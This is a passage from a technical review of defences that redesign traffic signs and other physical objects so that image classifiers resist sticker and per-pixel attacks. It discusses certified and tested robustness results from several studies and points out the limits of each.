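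The certificates cover only small per-pixel changes made in transit, which an authenticated connection would also prevent. Frosio and Kautz's diagram of their method includes attacks on the object itself, but they mark those attacks as untested.

A certificate against small changes to every pixel gives little assurance against stickers. In the two-pixel network, the design (0.8, 0.3) has a certificate against changes of 0.1, but an attacker who covers the second pixel with white gets (0.8, 1) and a margin of −0.8. On a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, a sticker covering 5% of the area lets the attacker set about 819 pixels to any value. In principle, interval bounds could handle stickers if the designer gave each covered pixel the full range from 0 to 1 and repeated the calculation for every possible sticker position. The ranges would be very wide, though, and Frosio and Kautz leave stickers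 to others who want to use their code.

Tilting or moving an object causes a similar problem. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that limits on the change to each pixel are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They also point out that a certificate shows only that an answer won't change for pictures close to the original, not that the answer is right. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get a certificate for every picture. An attacked picture can also get a certificate for the wrong answer.

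This objection is weaker while the characters are still being designed. The designer knows the right answer, and the certified error counts every wrong answer as a failure. A classifier that read all 62 characters as "A" would have a certified error of about 98%. Once the characters are in use, the objection applies fully. A scanner can calculate a certificate for a picture of an unknown character, but the certificate doesn't show whether somebody altered the picture before the scanner received it.

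Each certificate also holds for only one classifier. Frosio and Kautz say they don't know whether hardening for one classifier helps another. We can't assume it does, because the coloured borders that Wang and colleagues designed for a single network usually made other networks less accurate. A bank that prints its own forms and reads them with its own software could use A5/PC without changes. A road authority would have to persuade every car manufacturer to install the matching classifier and to calculate new certificates after each update. Frosio and Kautz propose certified road signs and certified sounds, but they built neither.

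### Proofs that cover a range of views

Few researchers seem to have followed A5 towards certified objects. In 2026, Liang and Pun still described methods for hardening images in advance as scarce, and A5 is the only one they present as certified. They support their own sharpening filter with measurements but no proof. *RED* (2024), which designs patterned backgrounds for road signs, also reports measured resistance to stickers without a proof. Shua and colleagues tried and failed to formally verify their redesigned road signs.

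Progress on certified classifiers might not change this quickly. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best training methods still rely on interval bounds, and that recent advances are smaller than they seemed, especially for larger attacks.

The most relevant advance is *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026), which proves statements about a whole range of camera positions at once, whereas A5 draws positions at random. The method works for flat objects such as traffic signs and runway markings. When a camera moves, its picture of a flat surface changes according to a fixed formula called a homography, which matches each pixel in the new picture to its place in the original.

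This is difficult because a pixel's brightness can change abruptly as the camera turns. In one example from Durand and colleagues, a single pixel goes from black to white and then to grey as the camera turns by up to 10 degrees in front of a sign. A per-pixel budget large enough to allow for this would allow almost any picture. Durand and colleagues instead enclose each pixel's brightness between straight lines that depend on the angle. They fit the lines to a sample of angles, then check how far the brightness could stray outside them between the sampled angles.

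That check uses a limit on how fast the brightness can change. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.4 at both 3 and 4 degrees, and its brightness can't change by more than 0.1 per degree. Then it can't exceed 0.45 at 3.5 degrees. If this bound is too imprecise, the method adds more angles. At the end it shifts the lines outwards by the largest possible error, so they are certain to enclose the brightness at every angle in the range. A verification program then follows the lines through the network, much as CROWN does, to check whether the answer can change.

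Durand and colleagues tested the method on standard test networks and on a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, and found weaknesses to camera movement in both. They assume that the object is flat, nothing blocks the view and the lens distortion is known. Under those assumptions, a positive result would cover a sign from every angle in the range, which is closer to certifying the sign itself than anything in A5.

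Their method treats the sign's appearance as fixed. To design a certified sign, a designer would have to search for colours and shapes that keep the correct label scoring highest from every view in the range, even with stickers on the sign. No published design appears to have done this yet.

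## A traffic-sign standard redesigned against attack

Frosio and Kautz proposed certified road signs but never built any. Shua and colleagues changed the standard that specifies what each road sign looks like, so that every sign made to it would be harder to attack. They included stickers among the attacks but have no proof that the redesigned signs resist stickers. The figures below come from the 2024 version of their paper, which was retitled *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* in an August 2025 revision.

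### A standard and the pictures it produces

Shua and colleagues define a standard *S* as a list that gives each class of sign an outer shape, a pictogram (the symbol inside) and a pictogram colour. Its instantiation, *I*(*S*), is the set of images that cameras record of signs made to the standard, from different angles and in different light. The min-max formula given earlier, in which the designer chooses *S* and the classifier *F* to minimise the loss under the worst attack, averages over these images. Adversarial training solves the same problem with *S* fixed, so it looks for the best classifier for existing signs. Letting the designer choose *S* as well can't make the best possible result worse, because the designer can always keep the old standard.

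A redesigned standard has to keep the signs' outer shapes, because a triangle means a warning and a red circle a prohibition. In their experiments, Shua and colleagues changed only the pictograms and their colours. They set no numerical limit on how much the designs could change, but tested afterwards whether people could still recognise the signs.

### Symbols first, then colours

A designer can follow a gradient to adjust a truck's color, but there is no obvious gradient from one drawing of a truck to another. Shua and colleagues therefore searched the internet for five alternative pictograms for each of seven signs, using terms such as "bike silhouette", and had a program choose among them.

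Five candidates for each of seven signs give 78,125 possible sets, far too many to test. The program instead used a greedy search, which chooses a design for one sign at a time and so has only 35 candidates to test. For each candidate, it generated a set of images, adversarially trained classifiers on them and measured the classifiers' robust accuracy. It kept the best candidate for each sign before moving on to the next. The order of the signs made little difference. A greedy search can, however, miss two pictograms that work well only in combination.

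Because adversarial training gave inconsistent results, Shua and colleagues trained five classifiers for each candidate, 175 in all, and compared the averages. At the average training times they report, training them all on one graphics processor would take about nine days for per-pixel attacks and about 60 days for stickers.

The colour search came next and used gradients:

1. Give each pictogram a starting colour, either mid-grey or random.
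2. Generate images of all the signs in their current colours, and adversarially train the classifier on some of them.
3. Take the next sign in turn and compute attacks on its images.
4. Work out how the pictogram's colour affects the loss on the attacked images.
5. Move the red, green and blue values by 0.01 each in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

Every colour change therefore responds to an attack on the current sign and the current classifier.

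The classifier has to be trained during the search. A classifier trained on black pictograms is most robust on black pictograms, so if its weights stayed fixed, any new colour would appear to reduce robustness. Shua and colleagues found that they couldn't improve robustness by changing the colours alone.

Shua and colleagues ran the search for 600 rounds against per-pixel attacks and 400 against stickers. Each round changes only one sign, so each sign gets about 86 changes in the per-pixel search and 57 in the sticker search. A colour value can therefore move by at most 0.86 in the first and 0.57 in the second. A value that starts at 0.5 can reach either end of its range, but in the sticker search one that starts at 0.7 can't reach 0, so the random starting colours may have influenced the final design. They ran the search ten times and reported the run with the highest robust accuracy on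 validation images, which were separate from the test images.

### Fourteen photographs and four stickers

For the instantiation step, Shua and colleagues adapted a method that Maletzky and colleagues had developed to test how well machines read pictograms from different sign designs. The program starts with 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways, seven round and seven triangular, and mirrors each one to make 28. It then replaces the pictograms in them with those of seven signs, three round (no overtaking, no overtaking by trucks, no trucks) and four triangular (slippery road, road works, children, cyclists crossing). Pasting each pictogram into every photograph of the matching shape gives 98 pictures.

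The program makes 225 versions of each picture by applying up to eight random effects, such as noise, motion blur and darkening, which gives 22,050 images. Shua and colleagues rewrote the effects so that the gradient can pass back through them from the finished image to the pictogram's colour. The test images come from four photographs kept out of training, so most of the variety in the test comes from artificial effects and very little from different roads.

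In both parts of the experiment, the attacker knows the classifier completely and counts any wrong answer as a success. The per-pixel attacks use AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. For stickers, the researchers first tried the method of Eykholt and colleagues, but the published sticker positions were for stop signs and worked poorly on other signs. They therefore wrote a stronger attack, which tries every position for each of four square stickers, keeps the positions that raise the loss most, and then optimises the stickers' colours. Together the stickers cover about 5% of the image. This attack beat all the others they tried against an adversarially trained classifier.

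### About half as many wrong answers under attack

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. All the classifiers had adversarial training against the type of attack in question, so the comparison is between old and new signs.

| Network and signs | No attack (per-pixel version) | Per-pixel attack | No attack (sticker version) | Sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, original | 87.84 | 49.25 | 95.81 | 67.53 |
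| ResNet, redesigned | 93.47 | 74.43 | 97.11 | 83.86 |
| MobileNet, original | 77.29 | 28.09 | 92.50 | 45.28 |
| MobileNet, redesigned | 89.33 | 60.58 | 95.58 | 69.86 |
| VGG, original | 87.98 | 48.55 | – | – |
| VGG, redesigned | 93.34 | 73.88 | – | – |

The redesign roughly halved ResNet's error rate under both attacks, from 51% to 26% in one and from 32% to 16% in the other. The paper's abstract gives 25.18 percentage points as the largest gain, but MobileNet gained 32.49 points against per-pixel attacks. VGG has no sticker results because adversarial training failed on the original signs.

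Clean accuracy rose in every comparison. Robust training often lowers a classifier's clean accuracy, but making the signs easier to tell apart can improve both clean accuracy and robustness.

Shua and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement came from the new designs rather than from the training during the search, which Frosio and Kautz's character experiment had left unclear. They trained new classifiers from scratch on the finished signs, using ordinary adversarial training. Robust accuracy against per-pixel attacks was within about 3 percentage points of the earlier result. The gap varied more against stickers, but it was only 1.66 points with all seven signs redesigned, so most of the benefit comes from the signs. With DAJAT, a different method of adversarial training, robust accuracy against per-pixel attacks was 69.26% on the new signs and 52.67% on the old ones.

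This matters for real roads because car manufacturers could train their own classifiers on the published standard, without the one the road authority used to design it. However, Shua and colleagues ran a separate search for each type of network, so the three networks in the table may have been tested on different signs. They don't report how well a VGG or MobileNet classifier does on signs designed with a ResNet. A road authority would need that result before it could choose one design for every car. The borders that Wang and colleagues designed for one network usually made others less accurate, but those other networks hadn't been trained on the new design.

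### Why the colours matter

Most of the gain came from the colour search. It tended to push colours towards the corners of the colour range, where red, green and blue are each fully on or fully off. Seven of these eight corner colours are usable: black, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. The eighth, white, would make a pictogram invisible on a white sign.

Shua and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to the search, giving each of the seven signs its own corner colour, assigned at random. Both this and completely random colours gave lower robust accuracy than optimised pictograms in their usual colours.

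They don't explain why, but a small calculation suggests a reason. In a 48-by-48-pixel picture, stickers covering 5% of the area hide about 115 pixels. Suppose two black pictograms cover 200 pixels each and overlap in 180. They differ in only 40 pixels, all of which an attacker might cover. If one pictogram is red, the two differ in 220 pixels, so at least 105 of the differing pixels stay visible. A different colour therefore helps most when two pictograms have similar shapes, as "no overtaking" and "no overtaking by trucks" probably do. A random assignment of colours might give those two blue and cyan, which are similar, and use red on a sign that was already easy to recognise. It might also put yellow on a white background, where it barely shows.

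Colour probably helps against per-pixel attacks for a different reason. A large patch of solid colour survives blur better than a fine outline does. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can't hide an outline, but blur and distance may already have made it faint enough for a small change to matter.

### What people made of the new signs

Shua and colleagues ran an online study to find out whether people could still read the signs. Each participant saw only one of the three designs: the original signs, the signs optimised against per-pixel attacks or the signs optimised against stickers. Participants first saw a legend with all seven signs and their meanings. They then classified 14 images, two of each sign, by choosing from seven answers. All three groups saw the same backgrounds, blur and noise.

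Of the 118 people who finished, Shua and colleagues excluded ten whose accuracy was unusually low. The remaining 108 had a median age of 29 and had held a driving licence for a median of six years.

| Signs | Average accuracy | Average mistakes in 14 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 0.8 |
| Optimised against stickers | 93% | 1.0 |
| Optimised against per-pixel attacks | 90% | 1.4 |

The difference between 94% and 90% was statistically significant. Shua and colleagues call it small, which is fair for the average score, but people scoring 90% made about two thirds more mistakes than those scoring 94%. The difference between 94% and 93% was not significant. With roughly 36 people in each group, this doesn't prove the sticker-resistant signs are just as easy to read, although any difference is probably small.

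Excluding the ten people for low accuracy could bias the results. They may have been clicking at random, but the signs may also have confused them. The paper doesn't report which groups they were in. If most of them had seen the redesigned signs, the averages would make those signs look easier to read than they are.

The legend also made the task easier than driving. Participants had just seen what each sign meant, so the study measured whether they could match a picture to a recent example. A driver who sees a magenta bicycle on a sign for the first time has no legend and only a few seconds to interpret it. The US Federal Highway Administration has studied whether drivers understand symbol signs and how far away they can read them. Older drivers did worse than younger ones on both, but the oldest participant in the online study was 64. The agency's *Exploring Human Behavior* (2025) describes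 its ongoing tests of new symbol signs for legibility and comprehension. The redesigned signs would need similar tests before anyone put them on a road.

Redesigning a sign needn't make it harder for people to read. In the Federal Highway Administration's earlier study, complete redesigns let drivers read signs from farther away, especially the signs that had been least legible. But those designers were trying to help drivers, while the search by Shua and colleagues rewarded only a machine's accuracy. A search could in principle account for both, for instance by rejecting colours with too little contrast against the background.

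### Ten minutes without a proof

AutoAttack failed on 74.43% of the test images of the redesigned signs, but a better attack might succeed on some of them. Shua and colleagues tried to rule this out with α,β-CROWN, a leading verification tool related to the CROWN bounds discussed earlier. When its bounds are too loose to give an answer, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one where the input to a certain ReLU is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, which makes the bounds tighter. But the number of cases can double with every split, so twenty undecided ReLUs could require about a million cases, and a ResNet has many thousands of ReLUs.

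Shua and colleagues gave the tool only images on which AutoAttack had failed. For ResNet, the tool found no successful attacks, but it also failed to prove that any image was safe, even with ten minutes per image and various settings. For VGG, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and it couldn't handle some of MobileNet's layers. The researchers didn't use the tool for stickers.

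They see the second program's failure to find any successful attacks as further support for the AutoAttack results. It is some support, because the program uses a different method. But AutoAttack had already failed on these images, so any remaining attacks were likely to be hard to find. Strictly, the results show only that ResNet would classify between 0% and 74.43% of images correctly under the worst per-pixel attack.

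The failure to find a proof isn't evidence against the signs either, because the ResNet was trained to resist simulated attacks, not to keep the bounds tight. A more informative test would be to train two small networks with interval bounds, one on the old signs and one on the new, and compare their certified errors. That would show whether the redesign makes signs easier to certify, but Shua and colleagues don't report such a test.

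### Are the simulated attacks a worst case?

Shua and colleagues didn't print any signs or stickers. They argue that real robust accuracy should be at least as high as the figures they report, because imperfect printing, imperfect placement and camera noise should make a real attacker's stickers less effective than simulated ones.

The simulated attacker computes new stickers for each photograph and knows exactly how the camera will record them, but a real attacker has to choose one set that will work as a car approaches. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* reports that digital attacks often fall short in the real world because light and angles vary. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) tested patches on pictures of real road signs, with more realistic lighting and positions, and concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. Even so, an attack can lose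 only a little of its effectiveness in the real world, as the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues showed.

However, the argument shows only that real stickers can do no more harm than the worst possible simulated stickers, while the 83.86% figure comes from the worst stickers that one search found. Because the search fixed the stickers' positions before optimising their colours, it may have missed more harmful combinations. If the worst possible stickers would reduce accuracy to 75%, for example, real stickers could reduce it to 80% without contradicting the argument. The attack was also chosen because it was the strongest of those tried, but a different one might be stronger against the new signs.

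The simulated photographs may also be too easy. Shua and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic images of the original signs and tested them on real photographs of German signs, without any attack:

| Training | Accuracy on synthetic images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.31% | 79.49% |
| Against per-pixel attacks | 86.49% | 73.47% |
| Against stickers | 95.81% | 93.38% |

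A classifier trained on real photographs got about 97% of the real test photographs right, so they weren't unusually difficult. The first two classifiers seem to have learned features of the synthetic images that real photographs lack. An attacker can always leave a sign alone, so a drop in clean accuracy also limits robust accuracy. The sticker version lost only 2.4 points, which is reassuring, but the test can't be repeated on the redesigned signs because there are no real photographs of them.

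Even if the simulation gave a correct lower bound on robust accuracy, it wouldn't give one on the improvement. Suppose printing and camera noise spoil most attacks, so that robust accuracy on the road is 92% with the old signs and 95% with the new ones. Both figures are higher than in the simulation, but the redesign adds only three points instead of 16. Hingun and colleagues found that an attack's success in simple digital simulations doesn't predict how well it works in practice, so the simulated improvement isn't a reliable guide to the improvement on the road.

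The argument also doesn't cover larger stickers or attacks that don't use stickers. *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous* (2024) describes attackers who use natural light to make machines misread signs. Such attacks might work better on signs that depend heavily on colour, because tinted light changes the colour the camera records. Tests with printed signs would settle some of these questions, and *RED*, which redesigns the backgrounds of signs, included such tests.

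### More signs than colours

Shua and colleagues say their method isn't ready for real roads. They redesigned seven signs, while the German collection they used for comparison has 43 classes. Seven may have been a convenient number, because there are also seven corner colours apart from white. With 43 signs, about six on average would have to share each corner colour, or some would need less distinct colours in between. The designer could still give different colours to the most easily confused signs, but the gain per sign would probably be smaller.

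The colours also have to exist as paint or reflective film. The colour search only keeps each value between 0 and 1 and, unlike the sticker search by Eykholt and colleagues, does not penalise unprintable colours, so the factory might have to replace the best colour with the nearest available one. The designer could avoid this by limiting the search to real sign materials.

Colour-blind drivers may struggle to distinguish two colours that a camera easily separates. They can still recognise a pictogram by its shape if it contrasts with the background, so the redesigned signs wouldn't necessarily be harder for them to read than signs with black pictograms. But nobody has checked, and Shua and colleagues say future designs should take colour blindness into account.

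A road authority would also have to decide which attack to design for. Optimising against stickers produces different signs from optimising against per-pixel changes, and the paper doesn't report how well either design resists the other attack. Designing against stickers seems better, because the sticker-resistant signs were easier for people to read and an authenticated camera link would deal with attacks on images in transit.

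Replacing the signs would cost money and take years, and classifiers would have to read both designs in the meantime. Shua and colleagues suggest that it might be more practical to start with number plates, which may face weaker economic and policy constraints. Plates already follow a standard that fixes their typeface, spacing and colours, and Germany has changed the lettering on its plates once to make tampering harder.

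## Traffic signs with patterned backgrounds

Shua and colleagues gave each sign's pictogram a single colour, but a full set of signs would need more distinct colours than there are. Jinghan Yang's *RED* (Robust Environmental Design) instead gives each sign several colours, arranged in a grid behind the symbol, so that every part of the sign can identify it. A classifier can then classify each small piece separately and combine the results by vote, and a sticker can change only the votes of the pieces it touches.

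### A grid of colours behind the symbol

Yang changes only the sign's background, keeping its outline and its lettering or symbol. An optimiser chooses a colour for each cell of a 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 grid. An ordinary sign corresponds to a one-cell grid. All signs of the same class get the same pattern, so a 3 by 3 design consists of 27 numbers (the red, green and blue values of nine cells).

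A grid can distinguish many more signs than a single colour can. A piece of the sign that shows a 2 by 2 block of cells, each in one of seven colours, can have 7⁴ = 2,401 different patterns. A 3 by 3 grid contains four such blocks, so 43 classes of German sign would need only 172 patterns for every block to be unique. Blur and shadow would make some patterns look alike, but many more are available than needed.

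The optimiser solves this problem:

min over *α* and *F* of the sum over *i* and *j* of *L*( *F*( *g*ⱼ( *x*ᵢ(*α*) ) ), *y*ᵢ )

Here *α* is the list of cell colours for all the classes, and *x*ᵢ(*α*) is photograph *i* with the new background on its sign. The function *g*ⱼ blanks out everything except piece *j*. As before, *F* is the classifier, *L* the loss and *y*ᵢ the correct answer. Each step changes both the colours and the classifier's weights, so the classifier learns to recognise the patterns while they become easier to recognise.

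The formula doesn't model an attacker. Yang considers this an advantage because the design doesn't depend on predicting the attack. Yang relies on the vote to deal with stickers. An appendix describes a version that also trains on simulated attacks, but gives no results for it.

To simulate the camera, Yang printed 22 colours and photographed them in varying light, at different distances and times of day. The program uses the results to adjust the grid's colours, then fits the grid onto signs in existing road photographs with the right perspective. The colour adjustment accounts for what a printer can reproduce, which the colour search by Shua and colleagues did not.

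### How many votes a sticker can change

Yang's voting method comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), who also proved a certificate for it in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. The method is related to the randomised smoothing discussed earlier, but hides pixels instead of adding noise. There are few enough image pieces to classify them all, so the certificate is exact and needs no random sampling.

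Levine and Feizi got their best results with vertical bands. Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide and each band is 4 pixels wide. One band starts at each column, and bands that run off the right edge continue on the left, so there are 32 overlapping bands. The classifier takes each band as input, with the rest of the picture blanked out, and casts one vote per band.

If a sticker 5 pixels wide covers columns 10 to 14, it overlaps the 8 bands of width 4 that start at columns 7 to 14. In general, a patch of width *m* touches at most *m* + *s* − 1 bands of width *s*. The other bands contain the same pixels as before, so their votes can't change.

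In the worst case, all 8 votes move from the correct class to its closest rival. Each move reduces the lead by two, so the correct class still wins if its original lead is more than 2(*m* + *s* − 1), or 16 votes in this example.

| Votes on the clean picture | Worst result after the attack | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 7 | 17 to 15 | Yes |
| 24 to 8 | 16 to 16 | Only if the right class wins ties |
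| 23 to 9 | 15 to 17 | No |
| 20, with 3 for each of four other classes | 12 to 11 | Yes |

Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough only if the leading class has a lower number than its rival.

The height of the sticker doesn't matter, because a vertical band is either touched or not. The certificate for a 5-pixel square therefore also covers a strip 5 pixels wide and as tall as the picture. The certificate gives no protection against a strip of tape one pixel high across the full width of the picture, because the tape touches every band. Several small stickers are also worse than one large one with the same total area. A 10-pixel square touches 13 bands, while four 5-pixel squares can touch all 32.

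On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified the right answer for 57.6% of pictures against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and the vote was right on 83.8% of clean pictures. The best earlier method, based on interval bounds, certified 30.3%. Wider bands are easier to classify, but a sticker touches more of them. Widening the bands from 4 to 11 pixels raised clean accuracy on the validation pictures from 84% to 92% but lowered certified accuracy from 58% to 45%.

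Classifying the small pieces more accurately improves the certificate without changing the proof. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of tiles and can skip the blank ones. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, their certified accuracy was 38%, compared with 18% for a ResNet-50. Yang aims for the same kind of improvement by changing what the pieces show.

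### Why ordinary signs are hard to certify

Road signs are harder to classify than they look because most of the information that separates one from another is in the middle. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) show how much trouble this causes in their paper *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. They tested PatchCleanser, a defence that hides one or two parts of a picture and classifies what is left. Its 36 overlapping square masks cover every possible position of an adversarial sticker of an assumed size. If the classifier gives the right answer for all 666 ways of using one or two masks, no such sticker can change the final answer.

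For stickers covering 2.4% of the picture, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 1.7% of ordinary German signs with a normally trained small network and 4.8% with a normally trained ResNet-50. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the edge of the picture, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. They could not certify any of the 651 speed limit pictures, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

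They then trained the classifiers on pictures with the masks applied, mostly near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, a large improvement for a change in training alone. But at least 40% of the pictures still have no certificate, even against a fairly small sticker. A designer could help by putting more information around the symbol, as Yang's grids do.

The grid comparison in *RED* gives the classifier's percentage accuracy when it sees only part of a sign. The figures seem to be for single pieces rather than votes.

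| Share visible | German, ordinary | German, 3 by 3 | German, 10 by 10 | US, ordinary | US, 3 by 3 | US, 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 48 | 61 | 50 | 50 | 96 | 90 |
| 20% | 71 | 98 | 88 | 65 | 99 | 92 |
| 26% | 84 | 99 | 99 | 78 | 99 | 99 |
| 40% | 95 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 99 | 99 |

With 20% of the sign visible, the 3 by 3 grid almost eliminated errors on both the US and German signs. With 13% visible, the US signs still did very well, but the German ones reached only 61%, perhaps because the US collection has 16 classes and the German one has 43.

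Yang's claim that accuracy on small pieces gets high as the grid gets finer holds for the step from one cell to nine, but the 10 by 10 grid did worse than the 3 by 3 grid at 13% and 20%. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the cells of a 10 by 10 grid would be about three pixels across, and a little blur would mix their colours. The 5 by 5 grid performed much like the 3 by 3, so there seems to be no reason to use more than a few large cells.

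### Tested accuracy, but no certificate

The main results in *RED* compare ordinary signs without voting, ordinary signs with voting, and redesigned signs with voting. The sticker attack is the one Eykholt and colleagues used on their stop sign. The other attacks place a patch covering 10% or 30% of the image. The table shows the percentage classified correctly.

| Signs | No attack | Stickers | 10% patch | 30% patch |
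|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, ordinary, no vote | 99 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| US, ordinary, vote | 82 | 88 | 75 | 63 |
| US, redesigned, vote | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 |
| German, ordinary, no vote | 99 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| German, ordinary, vote | 84 or 96 | 75 | 91 | 87 |
| German, redesigned, vote | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 |

Taken at face value, these are the best results of any redesigned sign. Voting alone lowered clean accuracy on the US signs by 17 points, and the new backgrounds restored all 17. With a 30% patch, the redesign cut the error rate from 37% to 5% on US signs and from 13% to 1% on German ones. Yang didn't test the redesigned signs without voting, so it isn't clear how much they would help a car that classifies the whole picture at once.

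All of these accuracies were measured in tests. Yang uses Levine and Feizi's vote but doesn't report how many pictures their certificate covers, although finding that number would only have required counting the votes on clean pictures.

A rough calculation suggests that the count might have been impressive for smaller patches. Bands of 4 pixels in a picture 32 pixels wide show 12.5% of it, close to the smallest pieces in the grid comparison. If the classifier labels 96% of them correctly, the right class gets about 31 of 32 votes, a lead of 30. A square patch covering 10% of the picture is about 10 pixels wide and touches 13 bands, so a lead of 27 is enough to withstand it. For an ordinary US sign, with half the pieces classified correctly, the lead can't exceed 16, just below the lead needed against even a 5-pixel sticker. But these averages may be misleading, since the errors probably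 cluster in the blurriest photographs. The paper's text also doesn't specify the shape of its pieces or how many of them vote.

No such certificate is possible for the 30% patches. A square patch of that size is about 17 pixels wide and touches 20 of the 32 bands, so the attacker might control most of the votes. Using 12-by-12-pixel pieces instead of bands wouldn't help, because the patch would touch 784 of the 1,024 pieces. Patches in research on certificates are usually much smaller. *CertMask* (2025), for example, tests patches of 1% to 3% on ImageNet and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10.

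If the redesigned signs really survive 30% patches, the classifier must often read a piece correctly even when a sticker covers part of it. This is plausible because a partly covered piece can still show a cell or two in the right colours, but weak attacks would also produce these results.

A car could rely on a weaker guarantee called certified detection, which ensures a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong answer but doesn't recover the right one. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach. Patterned signs seem well suited to it, because the pieces of a clean sign should agree and any disagreement would be suspicious. But as with the hidden codes discussed earlier, anyone with a sticker could trigger the warning.

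### Signs that the attacks were weak

Some of the accuracies under attack in *RED* can't be worst cases, because they are higher than the clean accuracies. With voting, ordinary US signs scored 82% without an attack and 88% with stickers. The main table also gives ordinary German signs 84% without an attack and 91% with a 10% patch. The appendix lists the clean figure for German signs as 96%, which removes that contradiction but not the one for US signs. In the grid comparison, 84% is the accuracy for pieces showing 26% of an ordinary German sign, so the two clean figures may come from pieces of different sizes.

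Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that an attack succeeds more often as its budget grows. If it doesn't, the attack is probably flawed. Yang's multi-patch attack lowered accuracy on ordinary German signs to 71% when the patches covered 25% of the image, but only to 85% when they covered 30%. An attacker allowed to cover 30% could have used the smaller patches, so worst-case accuracy at 30% can't be above 71%.

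These contradictions all involve ordinary signs, which would look worse under stronger attacks. But Yang used the same types of attack on the redesigned signs, so the 95% to 99% figures for those signs may also be too high.

It is only partly clear whether the attacks were adaptive. Yang designed the attack with several patches to get around the vote, a sensible choice given the arithmetic above. The redesigned signs still scored 93% on both collections when the patches covered 30%. However, Yang doesn't say whether the patches' colours came from an attack on the whole vote or on the classifier alone. Carlini and colleagues insist that the attack should have access to the complete defence.

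Ordinary gradient attacks fail against a vote because a small change to a pixel usually doesn't change any votes, so the gradient is zero. Levine and Feizi solved this by replacing each vote with the classifier's scores for that piece and attacking the average. They tried 80 random positions for each patch, with 150 steps at each, and checked after every step whether the real vote had changed. The same attack on patterned signs would be a much better test.

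Like the helpful patches discussed earlier, the published patterns could give a vandal a ready-made attack. A piece of an 80 km/h background stuck on a stop sign should produce votes for 80. "Stop" would still get the most votes if the sticker touched few enough pieces, but a 30% patch might touch most of them. Yang doesn't report this attack.

The published version of *RED* is a short one. An extended version is meant to test the signs with PatchCleanser and a related defence, but it does not seem to have appeared. In January 2026, the preprint was still the original from November 2024. Testing patterned signs with PatchCleanser would be especially useful now that Saxena and colleagues have measured how badly it does on ordinary ones.

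### Printed signs, simulated stickers

Unlike Shua and colleagues, Yang printed eight of the new designs, four from each country, including stop signs, speed limits, an arrow and a truck warning. Yang used 16-by-18-inch boards and photographed each sign about 50 times in different places, weather and light, either holding it or fixing it to a wooden stick.

The photographs gave almost the same results as the simulation. With a rectangular patch covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 95% for the US signs and 99% for the German ones, compared with 94% and 99% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the colours survive printing and ordinary daylight.

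The paper provides weaker evidence about attacks. It describes how Yang printed and photographed the signs, but not how anyone printed or applied stickers, so the attacks were probably added to the photographs on a computer. By contrast, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which researchers attached two printed bars to a real Speed Limit 35 sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers got 6 of the 16 answers right, and specially trained ones got 12. That test was tiny, and its stickers weren't designed for the classifiers tested, but it used real stickers.

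Yang also did not print ordinary signs for comparison. The figures for ordinary signs come from the existing US and German collections, which cover all the classes and contain other people's photographs. Yang's printed signs cover only four classes per country and were photographed with a good camera. Some of the difference between 63% and 95% on US signs could therefore come from the photographs rather than the backgrounds. Printing the same eight signs in their ordinary colours and photographing them alongside the new ones would have settled this with little extra work.

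### What drivers would see

A sign with a patterned background could be harder to read than one with a coloured pictogram. Black digits are clear on a yellow cell but nearly disappear on a dark blue one, and a digit that crosses both may lose part of its shape. Nothing in Yang's search keeps the symbol legible. Shua and colleagues asked volunteers to identify their new signs, but Yang reports no test with people.

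The grids also replace the plain background colour, which drivers often use to tell what kind of sign is ahead before they can read it. In the United States, most signs that state a rule have a white background, according to the reference site trafficsign.us, and drivers know a stop sign by its red as well as its eight sides. A background with red, green and yellow cells doesn't show drivers what kind of sign it is, and if every sign has one, the signs may also be harder to tell apart at a distance.

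The 2009 edition of the US sign manual, published by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), let road agencies create new word signs if they kept the shape and colour of standard signs with the same function. Using an unassigned colour first required an official experiment.

A designer could limit each grid to shades of the sign's usual colour. A stop sign in several reds would still look red to a driver, and the white lettering would stay legible if all the reds were dark enough. But a camera would have more trouble telling the cells apart, particularly at dusk, so the classifier would probably need larger pieces, and a sticker would touch more of them.

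## Audio signals

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that hardens a sound against attack. Frosio and Kautz list audio signals, road signs and fonts among the things A5 could protect, but all their experiments use images. Researchers who defend speech recognition usually change the recognition system instead. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) sorts the common defences into adversarial training, detection of altered inputs, and processing of the recording before recognition, none of which changes the original sound.

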